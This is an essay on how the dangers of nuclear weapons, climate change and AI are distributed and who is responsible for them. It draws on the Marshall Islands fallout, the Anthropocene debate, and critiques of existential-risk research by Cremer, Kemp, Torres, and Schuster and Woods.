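The fishermen had the highest external dose, so the signatories had a reason to choose them as their example. But the islanders also took radioactive material into their bodies. On Rongelap, the estimated thyroid dose from this material was 7,600 milligray, and young children received about three times as much as adults. The islanders would also have been better evidence for the Manifesto's argument that fallout can travel far, since Utirik is about 500 km from Bikini, much farther than the boat was.

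The United States carried out 67 nuclear tests in the Marshall Islands between 1946 and 1958. *Legacy of US nuclear testing in the Marshall Islands* (Makhijani, 2025) reports that American measurements show fallout affected the whole country, but the US government recognises only three atolls for cancer screening. It classes Majuro as a "very low exposure" atoll. Just after the hydrogen bomb tests of 1954, radiation there was tens of times the natural level, and it peaked at 300 times. Average thyroid doses on the "low exposure" atolls were 60% higher than those of people evacuated from Pripyat, the town beside Chernobyl.

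In 2010, researchers at the US National Cancer Institute estimated that fallout might account for up to 1.6% of all cancers among people who lived in the Marshall Islands between 1948 and 1970, or about 170 cases. The Nuclear Museum reports that their estimate for Rongelap was 55%. The national average obscures Rongelap's much higher share, and a world average would obscure the harm to the whole country, since 170 cancers among the 2.7 billion people then alive is one case per 16 million.

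This is another reason to doubt that all people were in equal danger, although it does not refute the Manifesto's claim that a nuclear war might kill everyone. For most readers in 1955, the danger was a possible future war, but the people of Rongelap had already had to leave their homes.

### Is the species responsible?

The most developed argument about responsibility concerns climate change. In 2000, the chemist Paul Crutzen and the biologist Eugene Stoermer proposed the name "Anthropocene", from the Greek word for human, for a new geological epoch in which people are a main influence on the planet. Geologists voted in 2024 against making it an official epoch, but the term is still widely used.

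In a 2009 essay, reprinted in Eurozine as *The climate of history*, the historian Dipesh Chakrabarty argues for thinking of humans as a species. He starts with farming, which became possible after the last ice age, when the climate grew warm and stable enough for grasses such as wheat and barley. Every later society, whatever its politics, has depended on these conditions, and capitalist and socialist countries alike disturbed them by burning fossil fuels. He argues that a history of capitalism can explain much of the burning, but not why a warmer planet is so dangerous to human life. To explain the danger, historians have to consider people as one form of life that depends on others.

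Chakrabarty expected critics to ask why he wrote about humanity as a whole when the poor have emitted very little. He replied that nothing in human nature made fossil fuels inevitable, and that rich countries could still owe more than poor ones. But he thought warming differed from an economic crisis because there were "no lifeboats here for the rich and the privileged". He pointed to drought in Australia and fires in wealthy parts of California.

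Malm and Hornborg (2014), in *The geology of mankind?*, argue that humankind in general neither created the fossil economy nor keeps it going. They consider the species category a mistake in analysis and an obstacle to action. Malm expanded this argument for general readers in *The Anthropocene Myth* (Jacobin, 2015). The human mastery of fire, to which some scientists trace the burning of coal, can't explain why one society built a coal economy. All societies share that mastery, and people had used fire for hundreds of thousands of years without building such an economy.

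Malm's alternative explanation focuses on who made the decisions. A small class of British factory owners installed the first steam engines. People in northern India knew about coal but had little interest in it, so the British used indentured labour to mine it. Energy use is still very unequal. The 19 million people of New York State use more energy than 900 million people in sub-Saharan Africa. Malm concludes that "if everyone is to blame, then no one is."

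On the causes of warming, Malm and Hornborg have the better argument, though Malm concedes that Soviet industry was at least as dirty as its capitalist rivals. This fits Chakrabarty's view that capitalism is only part of the explanation, but it doesn't make a herder in the Sahel responsible for warming. In *Planetary Humanities*, Chakrabarty discusses criticism from the philosopher Déborah Danowski and the anthropologist Eduardo Viveiros de Castro, who reject naming the epoch after any single candidate.

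The two sides disagree more directly about whether the rich can escape the effects of warming. Critics replied that richer households have insurance and cars to escape in. In *Whose Anthropocene?* (2016), Chakrabarty accepted that warming harms the poor more, but insisted that it harms everyone, and found it odd that scholars on the left shared some rich people's assumption that money will always protect the rich. He also thought rich countries were more likely to act from self-interest than from altruism. Who is right depends on how much warming there is. Insurance helps after a fire, but it would be worth little if harvests failed in most countries and the insurers went bankrupt.

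### From climate to weapons and AI

Chakrabarty distinguishes climate change, an unintended result of what billions of people do, from nuclear war, which would be a conscious decision by the powerful. Malm and Hornborg's point about responsibility therefore applies even more strongly to nuclear weapons than to the climate. Only nine states have them, and explaining who built them requires no theory about the human species. Yet the "we" in the Manifesto's question, "Shall we put an end to the human race?", includes the people of Rongelap, who had no nuclear weapons.

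AI falls somewhere between the two. A few companies build the most capable systems, and their executives could decide to stop. But if one of those systems escaped human control, the harm would probably be unintended, and investors, governments and many millions of customers help pay for the work. A customer who uses an AI system to write letters has some part in this, though a much smaller one than a chief executive who approves a training run.

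The phrase "a threat to humanity" describes who is in danger, and it becomes misleading when a listener takes it to mean that humanity is also to blame. A speaker can easily avoid this, as Stuart Russell did when he described companies as playing Russian roulette.

Malm also claims that thinking about the species induces paralysis, but he doesn't test this prediction about behaviour. The message tests by Trippenbach and colleagues didn't compare different ways of assigning blame either. Eurozine's *The politics of nature in the Anthropocene* raises a more practical doubt about whether people can act as a species at all. Nathan Sears had a similar worry, and Chakrabarty agrees that people never experience themselves as a species.

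### The destruction of whole peoples

Mitchell and Chaudhury (2020), in *Worlding beyond ‘the’ ‘end’ of ‘the world’*, ask whose world is meant when writers predict the end of the world. They examine popular works on human extinction and global catastrophe, and conclude that these works focus less on the future in general than on "securing white futures". They contrast these works with those of Black, Indigenous and other writers who imagine more just futures.

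In *Endgame Philosophy*, the first chapter of their book *Calamity Theory*, Joshua Schuster and Derek Woods object to Nick Bostrom's classification of genocide as terminal but only local in his grid of risks. Bostrom's example was the annihilation of several Native American nations. He wrote that from the perspective of humankind as a whole, even the worst disasters so far were "mere ripples on the surface of the great sea of life". In 2013 he published a graph of world population and pointed out that the two world wars, the Holocaust and the 1918 influenza barely show up on it.

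Bostrom's graph is accurate, and Schuster and Woods accept that he isn't denying anyone's suffering. "Local" correctly describes how far a genocide reaches, and "terminal" means that the victims' society does not recover. The classification becomes a ranking only when someone uses reach to decide what matters, as Bostrom does when he compares the disasters to ripples.

That ranking is hard to reconcile with some of the reasons philosophers give for thinking human extinction especially bad. If an epidemic kills 50,000 people scattered across the world, their languages and traditions continue without them. If it kills the last 50,000 members of one people, a language, a body of knowledge and a set of unfinished projects may end as well. The total number of human deaths is the same in both cases, but a single people can have the kind of common world that Jonathan Schell feared extinction would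 destroy. Anyone who accepts his argument about the species has reason to count the loss of that world in addition to the 50,000 deaths.

A total utilitarian could answer that the welfare of individuals is what matters, and that people elsewhere will still have good lives. Other defenders of the ranking can say that extinction would end every people at once, so it must be at least as bad as the loss of any one people. That seems right, but it doesn't follow that a small chance of extinction should take priority over a people in danger now.

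Drawing on Hannah Arendt, Schuster and Woods argue that genocide is itself a threat to the species because its perpetrators want to remove some ways of being human from the Earth permanently and remake what remains. This changes the meaning of "threat to the species", since no genocide has brought *Homo sapiens* close to biological extinction. Their complaint that research on human extinction neglects evidence from genocide is more convincing. In March 2020 they found 100 papers on "human extinction" in a database of academic research and 7,166 on "genocide". Historians of genocide know a good deal about how organised killers hunt for survivors and how some communities have kept going afterwards, which matters for estimating whether a hazard could kill everyone.

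The Potawatomi scholar Kyle Powys Whyte observes that colonised peoples have already endured much of what others now dread from the climate crisis, including ecosystem collapse, forced relocation and the loss of a culture. Human extinction would still be unprecedented, but many of the harms that might lead up to it have happened before.

The Good Robot, a podcast that interviewed the two authors, summarises their advice as encouraging cooperation and participation in social and ecological issues. This advice might improve many decisions, but it is too general to help a laboratory decide whether to build a mirror bacterium.

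Mitchell and Chaudhury make a broader charge about race, and one of their examples is weak. In 2008 the economist Robin Hanson suggested that a refuge against extinction might hold hunter-gatherers and subsistence farmers, who would know how to live without industry. He added that they would have to be "disciplined enough to wait peacefully in the refuge". Mitchell and Chaudhury read this as a proposal to imprison and enslave people of colour so that whiteness could regenerate. Hanson replied in *Bizarre Accusations* that he had meant to hire such people with their consent, and asked how repopulating the world with people of colour would promote whiteness.

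Hanson's reading of his own words is the more natural one, because "disciplined" can mean patient. But his original passage didn't mention consent or pay, and it assumed that the survivors in the refuge should work their way back to industry, though they might want something else. Critics can ask what the survivors would want without accusing anyone of planning slavery.

Not all critics want people to stop talking about the end of the world. *Apocalypse from Below*, an article in political theory, describes a long tradition that treats apocalyptic politics as dangerous and a group of recent theorists who defend such politics.

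### Whose values define the loss

Cremer and Kemp (2024), in *Democratising Risk*, argue that researchers on existential risk speak for all of humanity while relying on values that few people hold. Both have worked in the field themselves. They say its most influential texts combine total utilitarianism with two other beliefs:

- Transhumanism: there is value in moving beyond present human biology, for example through much longer lives or digital minds.
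- Strong longtermism: in some decisions, effects on the far future should outweigh everything else.

These beliefs affect what researchers count as a catastrophe. Bostrom's later work includes the permanent failure to reach "technological maturity", a state close to the greatest possible control over nature. Cremer and Kemp point out that this definition would put a fair and sustainable society that lasted a billion years with little new technology in the same category as extinction in a nuclear war next year. They doubt that many people would agree.

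They also object to the order of steps in Toby Ord's proposal that humanity should first make itself safe and then reflect at length on its potential. If an existential risk is a threat to that potential, people need some idea of what that potential is before they can tell which risks to remove.

The critical studies offer weak evidence about what most people believe. In one survey, 23.6% of philosophers identified with consequentialism, the family of theories that includes utilitarianism. In another, 90% of the 760 members of a transhumanist association surveyed in 2007 were men. Neither survey sampled the general public. The surveys by Coleman and colleagues did, and they suggest that concern for future generations is common. Giving that concern overwhelming weight seems uncommon, since few people in the study by Schubert and colleagues found extinction uniquely bad unless the researchers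 prompted them.

Cremer and Kemp accept that an unrepresentative view may still be correct, but they consider it risky to let one small group's view guide policy when nobody knows which moral theory is right. They note that the field's centres are mostly in Oxford, Cambridge and the San Francisco Bay Area, that very rich donors pay for much of the work, and that its ideas have reached the British government and the United Nations.

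Their main example of the effect on policy is Ord, who considered AI the greatest risk of the coming century but recommended research on making it safe, not delaying or stopping it. The example is weaker now that prominent people in the field have called for a ban on superintelligence. Longtermist values also do not clearly favour haste, since counting future generations lengthened the best delay in the calculations based on Bostrom's model of when to launch superintelligence.

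Émile Torres makes a more hostile version of the argument in Truthdig's *Does AGI Really Threaten the Survival of the Species?* (2023). Torres warns that "existential risk", in its technical sense, includes the loss of a future full of digital people spread across the universe. Torres thinks that this future is a narrow Western vision, designed without considering what Muslims, feminists or disabled people might want, and that the attempt to build it would leave most people worse off.

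Torres gives the example of OpenAI, whose stated mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity. The company hired a contractor that paid Kenyan workers as little as $1.32 an hour to sort through descriptions of violence and sexual abuse, and some of the workers were traumatised. Schuster and Woods quote a remark by Theodor Adorno that describes this use of the word well. He wrote that when "humanity" becomes jargon, it is "the most general and empty form of privilege".

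The Kenyan workers' pay is a fair objection to the company's account of whom it benefits, but it has no bearing on whether AI could kill everyone. Torres doubts that AI could do so for a different reason, the lack of a plausible mechanism. People can also warn about AI without sharing the vision that Torres attacks. The Pro-Human AI Declaration, for example, rejects nearly all of it.

### Extinction as common ground

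Torres, like Cremer and Kemp, accepts that literal extinction would concern almost everyone. Torres says people should care about it because they, their families and their friends would die. If a mirror bacterium killed every human being, it would not matter to the victims which country's laboratory had made it or who had profited. The critics' points about unequal responsibility and gain would still be true but would not be a reason to doubt that everyone was in danger.

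Researchers can therefore avoid most of the disputed values by studying extinction alone. Cremer and Kemp make a similar recommendation, which is to separate the scientific study of catastrophes and extinction from ethical debates about how bad extinction is and which kinds of society are worth having. A transhumanist scientist and a Catholic one could then work together to estimate the risk from a pathogen.

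The narrow definition has problems besides leaving out a permanent dictatorship. It doesn't tell a government how much to spend on preventing extinction, because that depends on how bad extinction would be. Cremer and Kemp also warn that asking of each hazard "would this kill everyone?" is a poor way to study extinction itself, since hazards combine. Climate change may not be able to end the species alone, but it may still make a fatal war or epidemic more likely. Cremer and Kemp would ask how much each process adds to the total risk.

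If forecasts for nuclear war are representative, most catastrophes would not cause human extinction, and it would matter a great deal who survived.

### Four questions about the hydrogen bomb

An analyst can report how a risk is distributed as well as its total for the species. For hydrogen bombs, the analyst would ask four questions about the tests and about a full-scale war between the United States and Russia.

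| Question | Tests in the Marshall Islands | Full-scale war |
|---|---|---|
| Who creates the risk? | The United States | Mainly the United States and Russia |
| Who gains? | The United States and the allies it protects | Nuclear powers and their allies, while deterrence prevents war |
| Who is harmed first? | People downwind, above all young children on Rongelap | People in the target cities, then people in countries that run out of food |
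| Who decides? | The US government | A few national leaders |

The tests could not have caused extinction, so their species total is zero. The total for the war is probably low. But most of the war's deaths would come from famine in countries that were not attacked, so a government there has reason to store food even if it can do nothing about the arsenals. Food reserves wouldn't make war less likely and might hardly change the chance of extinction, so an analyst who reported only that chance would have little reason to recommend them.

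Some of the answers are open to dispute. If deterrence has prevented a third world war, people in neutral countries have gained from it too, perhaps even the Marshall Islanders, but nobody can measure that benefit the way doctors can count cancers. The first row would also be different for a war between India and Pakistan, which complicates the argument that a few nations of the Global North are mainly responsible for nuclear danger.

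The four answers don't settle what a government should do when fairness and survival conflict, as they would in allocating places in a refuge. But to give those answers, the analyst would at least have to state who would be let in.

Cremer and Kemp want more people to have a say in such decisions, through surveys and public deliberation. How much that would help depends on who takes part. In April 1954, when the Marshall Islands were a United Nations trust territory under American administration, islanders petitioned the UN to stop the nuclear tests there. The United States continued testing there until 1958. The islanders needed the right to refuse the tests, because even a vote of all humanity might not have protected them. Almost everyone else lived far from Bikini, and many people believed the bombs kept them safe.
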